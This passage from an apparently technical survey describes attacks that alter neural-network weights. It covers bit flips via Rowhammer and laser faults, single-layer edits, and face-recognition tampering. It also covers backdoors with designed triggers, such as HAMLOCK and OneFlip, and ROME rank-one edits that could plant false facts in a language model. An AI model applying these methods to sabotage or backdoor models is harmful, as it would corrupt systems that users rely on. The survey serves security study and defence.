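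The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units that classifies an input $x_0$ correctly. The attacker may change each parameter by at most $\delta$, and wants a misclassified input to exist within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$. Yu and colleagues assume three things:

- Near $x_0$, no two scores differ by more than $A$.
- For every hidden unit, the output weights of any two classes differ by more than $c$.
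- At least a fraction $\eta$ of the hidden units have an output larger than $b$.

If the input has $n$ numbers, a suitable set of altered weights exists whenever

$$H > \frac{2A}{\min\{\varepsilon\delta(n-1),\, b\}\;c\,\eta}$$

Each active unit can shift the scores slightly towards the wrong class, and in a wide enough layer these shifts add up to more than the difference between the scores of the correct and wrong classes.

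A second theorem covers a whole population of inputs. It extends the assumptions above to all normal inputs and also assumes that these occupy fewer than $n - m$ dimensions of the input space, where $m$ is now the number of classes. This leaves directions in which normal inputs never vary. In the mail filter, this would be like having a hidden field that is always zero in ordinary mail. An attacker could give that field a large weight without affecting any ordinary message, then exploit the weight by filling in the field. The theorem requires $H$ to exceed the same expression with $\varepsilon\delta/m$ in place of $\varepsilon\delta(n-1)$. The altered network is then at least as accurate as the original, and at least half of the inputs have a misclassified neighbour within $\varepsilon$.

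That replacement greatly changes the number of hidden units required. For an image of 3,072 numbers and ten classes, with $A = 10$, $b = 1$, $c = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem for one input requires about 4,300 hidden units, while the theorem for the population requires more than 130 million.

Yu and colleagues argue that most networks meet the conditions because trained weights behave much like random ones. But $c$ has to hold for every hidden unit, and among random weights the smallest difference tends to shrink as units are added, so widening a layer may not be enough to satisfy the inequality.

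The result for deep networks mentioned earlier relies on depth instead of width. Yu and colleagues assume that the scores' sensitivity to the input stays below a fixed limit and that every layer passes on at least some minimum change. They also need conditions on the directions and dimensions of the activations. Each layer then gives the attacker a little more leverage, so the network has to be deep enough. Robustness here means the squared margin divided by the squared sensitivity to the input. This ratio only approximates the distance to the nearest adversarial input, so a low value doesn't prove that such an input is close.

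The experiments are better evidence about real networks. Yu and colleagues attacked VGG19, an image classifier they had trained to resist adversarial inputs, and let each weight change by up to a fixed percentage of its size. They also altered the network's normalisation layers.

| Change allowed | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% |
| 2%, random | 80% | 39% |
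| 2%, chosen by the attack | 78% | 38% |
| 10%, random | 78% | 34% |
| 10%, chosen by the attack | 77% | 8% |

The attack did hardly better than random changes at 2%, but at 10% it destroyed most of the network's robustness and lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. An attacker who can adjust many weights slightly can therefore do this in practice, but neither the theorems nor these experiments show that changing a single weight would be enough.

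## Attacks confined to one layer

The minimum-norm formula applies only once the attacker has decided what every score should be. In most published single-layer attacks, the attacker cares only about labels, so they have to search for a suitable change.

### Gradient descent, then trimming

Liu and colleagues introduced the gradient descent attack in 2017. The attacker needs the model's weights, one input and a layer to change. The attacker repeatedly adjusts that layer's weights in the direction that most quickly moves the model's output for the input towards a wrong label. Once the model misclassifies the input, the attacker removes unneeded changes. *Fault Sneaking Attack* describes this stage as repeatedly setting the smallest remaining change to zero and checking that the attack still works.

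Suppose gradient descent has overshot a little in the example of the mail filter and the spam message with four links and two exclamation marks. It has lowered the spam class's link weight by 0.06 and its exclamation-mark weight by 0.03, and raised the same two weights for the newsletter class by the same amounts.

| Trimming step | Spam score | Newsletter score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full change to four weights | 1.70 | 1.90 | Newsletter |
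| Restore spam's exclamation-mark weight | 1.76 | 1.90 | Newsletter |
| Restore newsletter's exclamation-mark weight | 1.76 | 1.84 | Newsletter |
| Restore spam's link weight | 2.00 | 1.84 | Spam |

The last step would undo the attack, so the attacker leaves that weight altered. Restoring the newsletter class's link weight instead would also undo the attack, so two weights stay altered. Lowering only the spam class's link weight, by 0.11, would have been enough to release the message. Trimming misses this solution because it removes changes but never enlarges one to make another unnecessary.

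The attack's more serious weakness is that it damages the model's performance on other inputs. Bai and colleagues re-tested it on an eight-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It succeeded on 99.8% of the chosen images, but the model's accuracy fell from 92.16% to 86.73%. They attribute this drop to the attack using no examples besides its target. In a two-dimensional test with four classes, the attack drastically moved the boundary of a class that was neither the true class nor the intended one.

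### Holding other inputs in place

In *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019), the attacker starts with a set of correctly labelled images, chooses new labels for a few, and requires the rest to keep theirs. Each image adds a penalty that falls to zero once the model gives it the label the attacker wants. The attacker minimises the total penalty plus a measure of the weight change, either the number of altered weights or the L2 norm of the change.

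The search alternates between these two goals. One step proposes a change that reduces the label penalties, and the next simplifies that change. To keep the number of alterations low, the second step sets those below a cutoff to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. To keep their size low, it shrinks them all in the same proportion. The method then records how far the two versions differ and uses that record to bring them closer in the next round.

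The researchers tried the attack on each of the last three layers of a handwritten-digit classifier, with no other images to protect.

| Layer | Weights and biases | Altered to relabel 1 image | Altered to relabel 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 205,000 | 14,016 (7%) | 120,597 (59%) |
| Second from last | 40,200 | 5,390 (13%) | 34,069 (85%) |
| Last | 2,010 | 222 (11%) | 1,755 (87%) |

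The paper attributes the lower counts in the last layer to that layer's more direct influence on the output. Layer size must also play a large part, because the attack altered a bigger share of the last layer than of the third from last. Still, the last layer was clearly the best target of the three for an attacker trying to alter as few weights as possible.

These counts are far above the true minimum. With one image to relabel and no other images' labels to preserve, the attacker could change a single parameter, raising the target class's bias until that class scored highest. The paper's own test with biases alone succeeded with two changes. It worked for one or two images but failed for four, because a bias adds the same amount to a class's score for every input.

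The side effects depend heavily on how many images the attacker includes. The next table gives accuracy on the whole test set after an attack on the last layer. Before the attack, accuracy was 99.5% for digits and 79.5% for CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Images in the attacker's set | Digits, 1 relabelled | Digits, 16 relabelled | Photographs, 1 relabelled | Photographs, 16 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
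| 50 | 85.2% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 76.4% |

The headline losses of 0.8 and 1.0 percentage points therefore come from an attacker with a thousand labelled images. This fits poorly with the paper's assumption that the attacker has neither the training nor the test data, because such an attacker would have to collect and label similar images.

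With one digit relabelled and nine protected, minimising the number of altered weights changed 1,026 of them. Minimising the size of the change altered 1,431 weights, but the overall change was less than half as large in L2 norm. Even 1,026 weights is about half the layer, which is far too many for an attacker who must flip each bit physically.

When the attacker relabelled one, two or four digits, the number of altered weights tended to fall as the set grew from 200 to 1,000 images. Extra conditions can never lower the true minimum, since any change that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one. The fall is therefore another sign that the search stops well short of the best solution. The paper instead attributes it to the additional protected images, which it says keep the new model closer to the old one.

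### Treating bits as the unknowns

An attacker who flips bits can't choose weights freely, so Bai and colleagues search over the bits directly. In their single sample attack (2022), the attacker picks one image and a wrong label for it, and uses 128 or 512 other labelled images to limit the effect on other inputs. The attack alters only the final layer's rows for the true class and the target class. In ResNet-18, each row has 512 eight-bit weights, so the two rows have 8,192 bits.

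There are far too many combinations of bits to try them all, and gradient methods can't be applied directly because a bit has no values between 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues get round this with geometry. The four possible settings of two bits are the corners of a square, and these corners are the only points that lie both within the square and on the circle that passes through them. The same holds for a cube and a sphere in higher dimensions, which can represent thousands of bits. The search can therefore pass through fractional values while the requirements to be within the cube and on the sphere gradually force every bit to 0 or 1.

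A third condition caps the number of flips. For most models the cap starts at five, and the attacker doubles it if the attack fails. The search also has to raise the target class's score above the original score of the highest-scoring wrong class, and lower the true class's score below that same original score.

Bai and colleagues adapted the two older attacks to eight-bit models and compared all three on 1,000 images per model. The single sample attack succeeded every time, and the other two at least 96.8% of the time. Each cell gives the average number of flips and the accuracy afterwards.

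| Model and images | Accuracy before | Gradient descent | Fault sneaking | Single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 27 flips, 86.73% | 186 flips, 88.38% | 5.6 flips, 88.20% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.20% | 22 flips, 85.51% | 254 flips, 88.80% | 7.4 flips, 86.06% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.50% | 19 flips, 69.26% | 441 flips, 69.27% | 7.4 flips, 69.41% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 73.31% | 197 flips, 73.29% | 1,030 flips, 73.28% | 70 flips, 73.28% |

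The single sample attack needs far fewer flips, but it doesn't always do less damage. On CIFAR-10 it lowers accuracy by four to seven points, slightly more than fault sneaking does.

Users may notice the attack on ImageNet despite the tiny loss in overall accuracy. A loss of 0.09 points on 50,000 test images is about 45 images, while the two classes whose weights changed have only about 100 test images between them. If most of the errors fall in those classes, someone who uses the model mainly for them would notice. In CIFAR-10, the two classes make up a fifth of the test set, which probably explains much of the larger loss there.

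The attack also assumes that the attacker can flip any bit precisely. Each row of ResNet-18's final layer fills 512 bytes, an eighth of a memory page, so several of the chosen bits usually share a page. Tol and colleagues calculated that pages with several suitable weak cells are extremely rare. The flip counts are therefore better evidence of how fragile these models are than of what a Rowhammer attacker could do. ROBBIN (2026) later avoided this limitation by planning the attack around one chip's weak cells.

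### Merging and splitting faces

A face recognition system usually turns each photograph into a vector and declares two photographs to be of the same person if the angle between their vectors is below a threshold, so it doesn't need a fixed list of classes. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) attack such a system by editing the matrix that produces the vectors. Their method, Weight Surgery, uses only the model's weights and some photographs of the targeted people, without training data or gradients.

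The edit is a projection, which flattens the space along one direction. For example, if arrows in two dimensions all start at the origin, flattening along the vertical axis sets each arrow's height to zero and leaves only its horizontal part.

Suppose Ann's photographs give arrows that point almost straight up, such as (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1). The angle between them is about 11 degrees, so the system recognises her. If the attacker flattens along Ann's direction, the arrows become (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), which point in opposite directions. The system compares only the arrows' directions, not their lengths, so the two photographs now appear to show different people. Ben's arrows, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), both become (1, 0), so the system still recognises him.

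Merging two people uses the same operation. Suppose Carl's arrow is (0.7, 0.7) and Dana's is (0.7, −0.7). The arrows are at a right angle and differ only in the vertical direction. Flattening along that direction turns both into (0.7, 0), so the system identifies Carl and Dana as the same person.

The edit doesn't ruin recognition for everyone else in FaceNet, the system that Zehavi and colleagues attacked. FaceNet represents faces as vectors in 512 dimensions, so 511 remain after the edit, and a typical other person's vector extends very little along the removed direction. In a three-dimensional space, the same edit would ruin recognition because only two dimensions would remain.

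To carry this out, the attacker averages the arrows of each targeted person's photographs. The flattening direction $x$, scaled to length 1, is one person's average for a split and the difference between two averages for a merger. The attacker then replaces the final matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W - x\,(x^{\top}W)$$

This is a rank-one change. Flattening shortens Carl's and Dana's arrows but leaves the differences between their photographs as large as before, so the angles between photographs grow. The attacker compensates by also stretching the space by a factor of about 1.4 along the merged direction. Stretching further would merge the two people more reliably but distort everyone else's arrows more.

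Zehavi and colleagues tested two versions of FaceNet, each trained on a different photo collection, on a standard benchmark and a harder one in which different people look alike.

| FaceNet version and benchmark | Accuracy before | Photograph pairs split | Photograph pairs merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on VGGFace2, standard | 99.35% | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| Trained on VGGFace2, harder | 94.85% | 99.48% | 77.48% |
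| Trained on CASIA-WebFace, standard | 98.30% | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| Trained on CASIA-WebFace, harder | 92.75% | 99.53% | 67.52% |

Accuracy on other people fell by at most 0.19 points. The harder benchmark leads to a stricter threshold, so the system classifies more pairs as different. This makes the splitting attack more effective and the merging attack less effective, so an owner can weaken the merging attack by setting a strict threshold.

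Several attackers could also edit the same model without knowing about one another. After ten separate edits, each splitting one celebrity's identity, every edit still worked on at least 96.39% of that celebrity's photo pairs. Accuracy on other people fell only from 99.35% to 98.87%.

Weight Surgery suits a malicious supplier who can replace the model file. Developers often retrain only the last layer of a public model, so the supplier could pass the edit off as ordinary fine-tuning. The basic version can be detected because flattening the weight matrix lowers its rank by one, but a modified version hides the drop in rank.

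### A backdoor in one layer

Weight Surgery needs no trigger because the person's own face activates it. A conventional backdoor must recognise a trigger and change the model's answer, and the final layer can do both if the attacker also designs the trigger. Bai and colleagues showed how much the trigger contributes in such an attack on ResNet-20. With a 6 × 6 pixel patch, the attack needed 14.9 bit flips on average and cut ordinary accuracy to 51.84%. It needed only 0.1 flips with a 16 × 16 patch, which covers a quarter of the image, and accuracy stayed at 92.15%. The larger patch fooled the model with almost no changes to the weights, so a low flip count is a poor measure of the backdoor unless the trigger is small.

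*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that fixes the trigger in advance and looks for weights to change in the running model. The attacker copies some of the training examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the desired wrong labels. The attacker then averages the gradient over all the examples to find which weights would help most, and retrains only a limited number of them, usually a block stored side by side.

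A patch counted as effective if the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs and ordinary accuracy fell by no more than five points. For a classifier of malicious PDF files, changing ten weights in the first layer was enough to meet both conditions. The backdoor's success rate rose from 54% to 93%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 96.5% to 95.5%.

The digit classifier was harder to attack. The only effective single-layer patch changed 1,000 weights in the first layer. That layer has 32 filters of 5 × 5 weights, or 800 weights, so the patch replaced the whole layer. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 46 million parameters, no small patch in a single layer looked sufficient. This failure is weak evidence because Costales and colleagues trained each single-layer patch for only 500 steps to save computing time, compared with 10,000 steps for patches across all the layers.

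Even when an early layer detects the trigger, later layers still have to turn that signal into the wrong answer. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) moves this second step into hardware. The attacker alters one neuron in the first layer so that it responds only to the trigger, and a malicious circuit in the chip monitors that neuron and changes the result.

To make the neuron selective, the attacker sets all its weights to zero except those on the few pixels where the trigger will appear. Suppose four pixels have weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The weighted sum is largest, at 0.7, when the first and third pixels are white and the others black, so that pattern becomes the trigger. With a bias of −0.6, the neuron outputs 0.1 for the trigger. A patch of uniform brightness gives a weighted sum of zero, so the neuron stays off. An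 ordinary image can activate the neuron only if it has nearly the same pattern in those pixels.

Amgain and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with 3 × 3 triggers. The altered models misclassified at most 0.6% of triggered images as the target class on normal hardware, and 100% on the malicious chip. The alteration lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 2.6 points on ImageNet and by less on the other datasets. The chip's circuit only has to read the sign or exponent bits of the neuron's output and, when they indicate the trigger, add a large amount to the target class's score.

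HAMLOCK confines its weight changes to one layer, but it also requires control over the design or manufacture of the chip. Amgain and colleagues limit the attack to custom accelerators, not ordinary GPUs. It shows that the weights can contain part of a backdoor without producing any wrong answers on their own, so testing the model on other hardware would not reveal the attack.

### Rewriting a fact in a language model

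ROME, an editing method from 2022, changes facts stored in a language model, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by altering one matrix in one feed-forward layer. A feed-forward layer is the part of a block that processes each token separately. The method works even though a language model has no class row for such a fact. ROME's inventors wanted to study and correct what models store, but an attacker could use the same edit to plant a falsehood.

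ROME treats the matrix as a lookup table. When the model processes the subject's name, a characteristic set of activations $k$ enters the matrix, and the matrix's output influences what the model generates about the subject. ROME first searches for an output that would make the model generate the new fact. It then adds a rank-one change $uv^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $u$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one, and $v$ satisfies $v^{\top}k = 1$. This adds the full correction $u$ to the output for $k$, and $(v^{\top}z)u$ to the output for any other activations $z$.

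Many choices of $v$ satisfy this condition. The minimum-norm formula gives the shortest, while ROME uses the one that disturbs the layer's output on typical text least. Suppose $k$ is (1, 1), and in ordinary text the first activation has an average square of 4 and the second an average square of 1, with no correlation between them. The shortest choice is (0.5, 0.5), which gives an average squared disturbance of 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25. ROME uses (0.2, 0.8), which puts less weight on the first activation and reduces the disturbance to 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.8.

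The disturbance is smaller but not zero, and later work found several side effects. Edited models often repeat the new fact when asked directly but fail to draw its consequences. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still give directions to it through Paris. Edits can also unintentionally change answers about related subjects. Damage tends to build up over many successive edits. Occasionally a single edit makes a model incoherent, although researchers traced some of these collapses to details of how the software computed the edit.

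An attacker who wants one false answer may not mind the inconsistencies, though a user who asks follow-up questions could notice them. The memory attack by Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) has since shown that rank-one editing, originally a research tool, can corrupt a running model.

### Early, middle and final layers

The best layer to attack depends on the attacker's goal. The final layer is usually the easiest place to change the label of one chosen input, because no later layer can weaken or distort the change. It also has a separate row of weights for each class, so the attacker can leave most classes' scores unchanged. However, an attack on this layer alone cannot separate two inputs that earlier layers turn into the same features.

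Early layers suit an attacker with a fixed trigger because they receive the trigger's pixels or values directly. They also suit sabotage. For example, flipping a single sign in an early layer ruined ShuffleNetV2. However, every later calculation depends on these layers, so a careless edit has widespread effects. The effect of a subtle edit may also fade before it reaches the output.

Changing weights in both the first and last layers can work better than changing either layer alone. In the digit classifier, Costales and colleagues found that changing 100 weights in each produced a backdoor that worked on 98.85% of triggered images, while accuracy on ordinary images was 98.39%. Pairing the first layer with either middle layer did not produce an effective patch. This fits the design of HAMLOCK, in which recognition happens near the input and the answer is changed at the output.

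Middle layers are harder to generalise about. In a ten-layer model that predicts steering angles, a patch to 100 weights in the eighth layer was effective, although the test counted any prediction within 30 degrees of the attacker's target as a success. For the large CIFAR-10 classifier, Costales and colleagues chose layers 1, 5, 18 and 32, partly because the two middle ones had done better in the short trials. Changing 250 weights in each, about 0.002% of the model, produced a backdoor that worked on 92.79% of triggered images. They called the choice of layers an educated guess, since there were tens of thousands of possible combinations.

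ROME edits middle layers of a language model because experiments suggested that the model retrieves facts about a subject there. Later researchers found that such experiments poorly predict which layer is best to edit, and that edits to other layers often work as well. Protecting only the layer where a model seems to store a fact therefore may not stop an attacker from changing that fact.

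## Changing one parameter of an image classifier

A single-parameter attack can be as simple as raising one bias. Liu and colleagues proposed this single bias attack in 2017, along with a gradient descent attack, and let the attacker set the bias to any value. Later researchers studied attacks that flip just one bit, first to ruin a classifier and later to plant a backdoor in one.

### Raising one bias

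According to *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu and colleagues had observed that some parameters control a network's outputs linearly. The biases in the last layer are the plainest example, because the network adds them to the scores whatever the input. If the attacker raises the bias of class $c$ by $\delta$, the network predicts $c$ for every input on which

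$$\max_{i \neq c} y_i - y_c < \delta$$

where the $y$ values are the original scores. In the mail filter, the attacker might raise the newsletter bias.

| Message | Original decision | Lead over newsletter | Bias raised by 0.5 | Bias raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender, 4 links, 2 exclamation marks | Spam | 0.40 | Newsletter | Newsletter |
| Unknown sender, 5 links, 2 exclamation marks | Spam | 0.35 | Newsletter | Newsletter |
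| Unknown sender, 2 links, 3 exclamation marks | Spam | 0.90 | Spam | Newsletter |
| Known sender, 1 link | Personal | 0.20 | Newsletter | Newsletter |
| Known sender, no links | Personal | 0.70 | Personal | Newsletter |

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the message in advance, because a large enough increase works on any message. But the attacker can't pick out one message, because any increase that releases it also releases every other message with a smaller lead, including personal mail.

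A bias in an earlier layer affects the scores through the weights in later layers. Suppose a hidden unit feeds the spam score with a weight of 0.1, the newsletter score with 0.3 and the personal score with −0.2. Once the unit is on, adding 1 to its bias narrows spam's lead over newsletter by only 0.2. If spam leads by 0.4, the attacker has to raise the bias by more than 2. When the unit's sum for this message is −5, the bias has to rise by more than 7, because the first 5 only bring the sum to zero. The size of the effect therefore depends on the input. The outgoing weights also determine which class benefits, so raising this bias can never make the filter choose "personal".

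*An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hidden-layer version works only in networks with ReLU and needs a severe change to the bias. ReLU matters because its output can grow without limit. A sigmoid unit's output never exceeds 1, so in the example it could narrow the gap by at most 0.2, however large its bias.

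### Testing every bit

An attacker who causes a memory fault can flip a bit of the bias but can't freely choose its new value. Hong and colleagues studied single bit flips in 19 image classifiers, which covered six architectures and their variants. The classifiers were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and all stored their parameters in FP32.

The study measured damage as the share of the original accuracy that a flip removes:

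$$\text{relative accuracy drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The researchers counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its 32 bits caused accuracy to drop by more than 10%. For the eight digit classifiers, they flipped every bit of every parameter and tested each change on all the validation images. Doing the same for the ImageNet version of VGG16 would have taken about 942 days on their equipment, so they took shortcuts with the larger models.

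| Task | Models | Bits tested | Images used | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8 | Every bit | All | 45–51%, but 99% in one model |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | Exponent bits of every parameter | A tenth | 41–47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | Top exponent bit of 20,000 random parameters | A tenth | 41–49% |

The ImageNet figures are averages over five random samples. They are probably slightly too low, since flipping other bits may also do harm. The exhaustive and sampled results agree closely, which suggests that the shortcuts worked well.

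Many of these flips removed much more than 10% of a model's accuracy. In three of the ImageNet models, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, nearly as many parameters could each remove more than 80% of the accuracy as could remove 10%. According to the abstract, most of the 19 models had at least one parameter that could remove more than 90% when corrupted; according to the introduction, all of them did. The abstract's more cautious claim is safer to rely on. On a ten-class task, a model that loses more than 90% of its original accuracy scores below 10%, which is worse than random guessing.

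### Why about half the parameters are vulnerable

Whether a flip did harm depended mostly on the bit's position. Nearly all the harmful flips were in the exponent, especially its top bit. Flipping one of the next three bits rarely did anything, because those bits are already 1 in most trained weights, so flipping one to 0 only shrinks the weight.

In the five models for which Hong and colleagues counted harmful bit flips by direction, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. The CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet had about 1.19 million of them. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks a weight, and flipping the sign bit changes a typical weight by at most 2.

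An attacker with physical access may be able to flip a chosen bit in the harmful direction, from 0 to 1. Dumont and colleagues aimed a laser at the flash memory of a small microcontroller and could change any chosen bit of a 32-bit word from 0 to 1 as the processor read it, but not from 1 to 0. The stored data stayed intact, so this fault would not persist as a Rowhammer flip does. They did not try it on a neural network.

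The sign of the weight explains why the vulnerable share is close to half. When a flip makes a positive weight enormous, the unit it feeds produces an enormous output that overwhelms the rest of the network. When a flip makes a negative weight hugely negative, the unit's sum also becomes hugely negative, and ReLU replaces it with zero. The network has then lost one unit, which it can usually tolerate. Roughly half of a network's weights are negative, and these were mostly safe in the middle layers but vulnerable in the first and last. The last layer has no ReLU to stop a huge negative score, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a corrupted weight in the first layer acts much like a corrupted input.

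They tested this explanation by retraining a digit classifier with PReLU, an activation function that lets negative values through at a reduced size. The share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. This is strong evidence because the networks were otherwise built the same way.

Other design choices made little difference. Doubling the width of the layers left the vulnerable share at about 50% in a digit classifier and 47% in a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the number of vulnerable parameters grew in proportion to the size of the network. Dropout (switching off random units during training), alone or combined with batch normalisation (rescaling a layer's outputs to a standard range), lowered the vulnerable share by at most 6.3 percentage points. Both techniques tend to keep weights small, but small weights give little protection because flipping the top exponent bit turns even a weight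 of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

Among the ImageNet models, InceptionV3 had the lowest share, 40.8%, but that figure includes parameters in a part of the network used only during training. Excluding them raises the share to 46.5%.

Hong and colleagues also looked for single flips that would move a particular image into a particular wrong class while reducing the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Such flips were rarer, but in a digit classifier with 21,840 parameters, a flip in any one of 141 could turn a chosen 4 into a 6. In the CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet, between 3,000 and 8,000 of the 2.5 million parameters worked for some pairs of classes.

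### From vulnerable parameters to memory faults

Hong and colleagues estimated how easily an attacker could exploit these parameters by simulating Rowhammer with a database of bit flips other researchers had recorded on 12 memory set-ups. They had first built the attack on real machines, but decided that results from their own memory chips would not generalise.

The stronger of the two simulated attackers knows the model and can aim a flip at a chosen parameter, so it only has to find one weak memory cell that lines up with a harmful bit. Depending on the set-up, the attacker had to hammer between 4 and 4,679 rows of memory, with a median of 64. At 200 milliseconds per row, the search takes from about a second to 16 minutes. The figures were identical for all five ImageNet models. A four-byte parameter can start at 1,024 positions within a memory page, and each model had so many vulnerable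 parameters that the attacker could match one to almost any suitable cell.

The weaker attacker knows nothing about the model and can't control where flips land in the victim program's memory. Hong and colleagues ran this attack 25 times per set-up on VGG16, with up to 300 hammering attempts in each run. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs did serious damage, with a range from 24 in the most flip-prone set-up to one in the least flip-prone. That one success came from a single flipped bit, which removed 99.9% of the model's accuracy. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, probably because parameters take up most of its memory.

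The blind attack often needed several bit flips, so it isn't strictly a single-bit attack. Hong and colleagues estimated that one random flip in VGG16 has about a 1.3% chance of causing serious damage, which is the share of vulnerable parameters (42.1%) divided by the 32 bits in each parameter.

### Progressive bit search

These results depend on the enormous values that floating-point formats allow. When Hong and colleagues tested an INT8 version of LeNet5, a small digit classifier, the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49% to zero. Rakin and colleagues therefore used progressive bit search to look for a short series of bit flips that would ruin an INT8 model. Their attacker changes more than one parameter, but chooses each flip as a single-bit attacker would.

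The attacker needs the model's weights and a small sample of inputs, by default 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. The correct labels are unnecessary, because the attack uses the undamaged model's own outputs as the answers to move away from. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the sample and calculate how the loss would respond to each stored bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient, flip it, measure the new loss and restore the bit.
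3. Compare the measured losses across the layers and permanently flip the bit that produced the largest.
4. Start again with the altered model, until its accuracy is no better than guessing.

The gradient for a bit comes from the gradient for its weight. If the bit is worth $v$ (−128 for the sign bit) and the step size is $s$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = v\,s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

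For example, a weight might be stored as the integer 25, or 00011001, with a step size of 0.01, and the loss might rise by 2 for each unit added to the weight. The bit worth 64 is 0 and has a gradient of 64 × 0.01 × 2 = 1.28, so flipping it would raise the loss by an estimated 1.28. The sign bit has a gradient of −2.56, which is larger in magnitude, but the attack does not flip it because changing it from 0 to 1 would lower the weight and therefore the loss.

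The gradient gives a linear estimate, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as flipping a high bit, so the second step tests each layer's best candidate instead of relying on the estimate alone. Testing only these candidates also reduces computation, since each round needs just one trial per layer even though ResNet-18 has 93.5 million stored bits.

| ImageNet model | Stored bits | Accuracy before | Flips to reach below 0.2% |
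|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

The flip counts are medians of five trials, and random guessing on ImageNet would score 0.1%. The attack also worked with a sample of only 16 images. On CIFAR-10, it took 6 to 31 flips to reduce the accuracy of four INT8 networks to random guessing, and storing the weights in four or six bits gave no consistent protection. The true minimum could be lower, because the search picks the best next flip each time and never revisits earlier choices.

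In VGG16, twenty bit flips confined to the first layer cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that later layers amplify early errors. They add that this explanation may be too simple, because the flips chosen in ResNet models were spread more evenly across layers.

### Why random flips do so little in INT8

In the same study, 100 random flips reduced the accuracy of the INT8 version of ResNet-18 by only about 0.6%. Most random flips land on bits that hardly matter. Half of an INT8 weight's bits are worth 8 steps or less, and only one in eight is the sign bit, so about a dozen of the 100 flips would have hit one. Even a sign-bit flip changes a weight by little more than the size of the largest weight in its layer. The altered weights were also scattered among more than 11 million others, and some raised a score while others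 lowered it. Progressive bit search picks large changes that all increase the model's error, and it recalculates after each flip so that the next one builds on the damage.

For comparison, Rakin and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of one random weight in the floating-point version of ResNet-18, and the network stopped working. Hong and colleagues' larger samples suggest that flipping this bit would have the same effect for slightly under half of randomly chosen weights. The random test on the INT8 model covered only its integer weights. Abumandour and colleagues later showed that a random flip among the few numbers that such models keep in wider formats can be devastating.

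### A backdoor from one flipped bit

Flipping one bit can easily ruin a classifier with floating-point weights, because the attacker doesn't need to limit the damage. A backdoor is harder to insert because it must preserve the classifier's predictions on ordinary inputs. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) inserted one in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* with OneFlip, in which the attacker moderately increases one weight in the last layer and then designs a trigger to exploit the change.

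Suppose a feature contributes to the target class with a weight of 0.3 and to a rival class with a weight of 0.4. Flipping one bit can raise the target-class weight to 1.2.

| Input | Value of the feature | Added to target score, before flip | Added to target score, after flip | Added to rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Image with trigger | 10 | 3 | 12 | 4 |

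On the ordinary image, the flip adds only 0.09 to the target class's score, which rarely changes a prediction. The trigger alone raises the rival class's score more than the target's. Together, the flip and the trigger raise the target's score by 8 points relative to the rival's.

Li and colleagues wanted to use a larger weight and a weaker trigger, since a strong trigger is easier to see. They tried setting each last-layer weight of a ResNet-18 to values from 1 to 40, and found that many could be set as high as 30 without much loss of accuracy. But one bit flip can't produce such a value. Flipping the top exponent bit of a typical weight gives an enormous number, and flipping any other bit leaves the weight below 2, so the attack has to rely mostly on the trigger.

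The attacker looks for positive weights in which the top exponent bit is 0 and exactly one of the other seven exponent bits is 0. Flipping that second 0 to 1 raises the weight to a value from 1 up to 2. A weight between 0.5 and 1 doubles, one between 0.25 and 0.5 quadruples, and one between 0.0625 and 0.125 grows sixteenfold. Such weights made up between 7% and 15% of the last layer in the four main models tested. Every class had at least 27 of them, so the attacker could choose any class as the target.

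The attacker then tests each candidate flip on 1,024 ordinary images and discards those that lower accuracy by more than 0.1%. For each remaining feature, the attacker fits a trigger consisting of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

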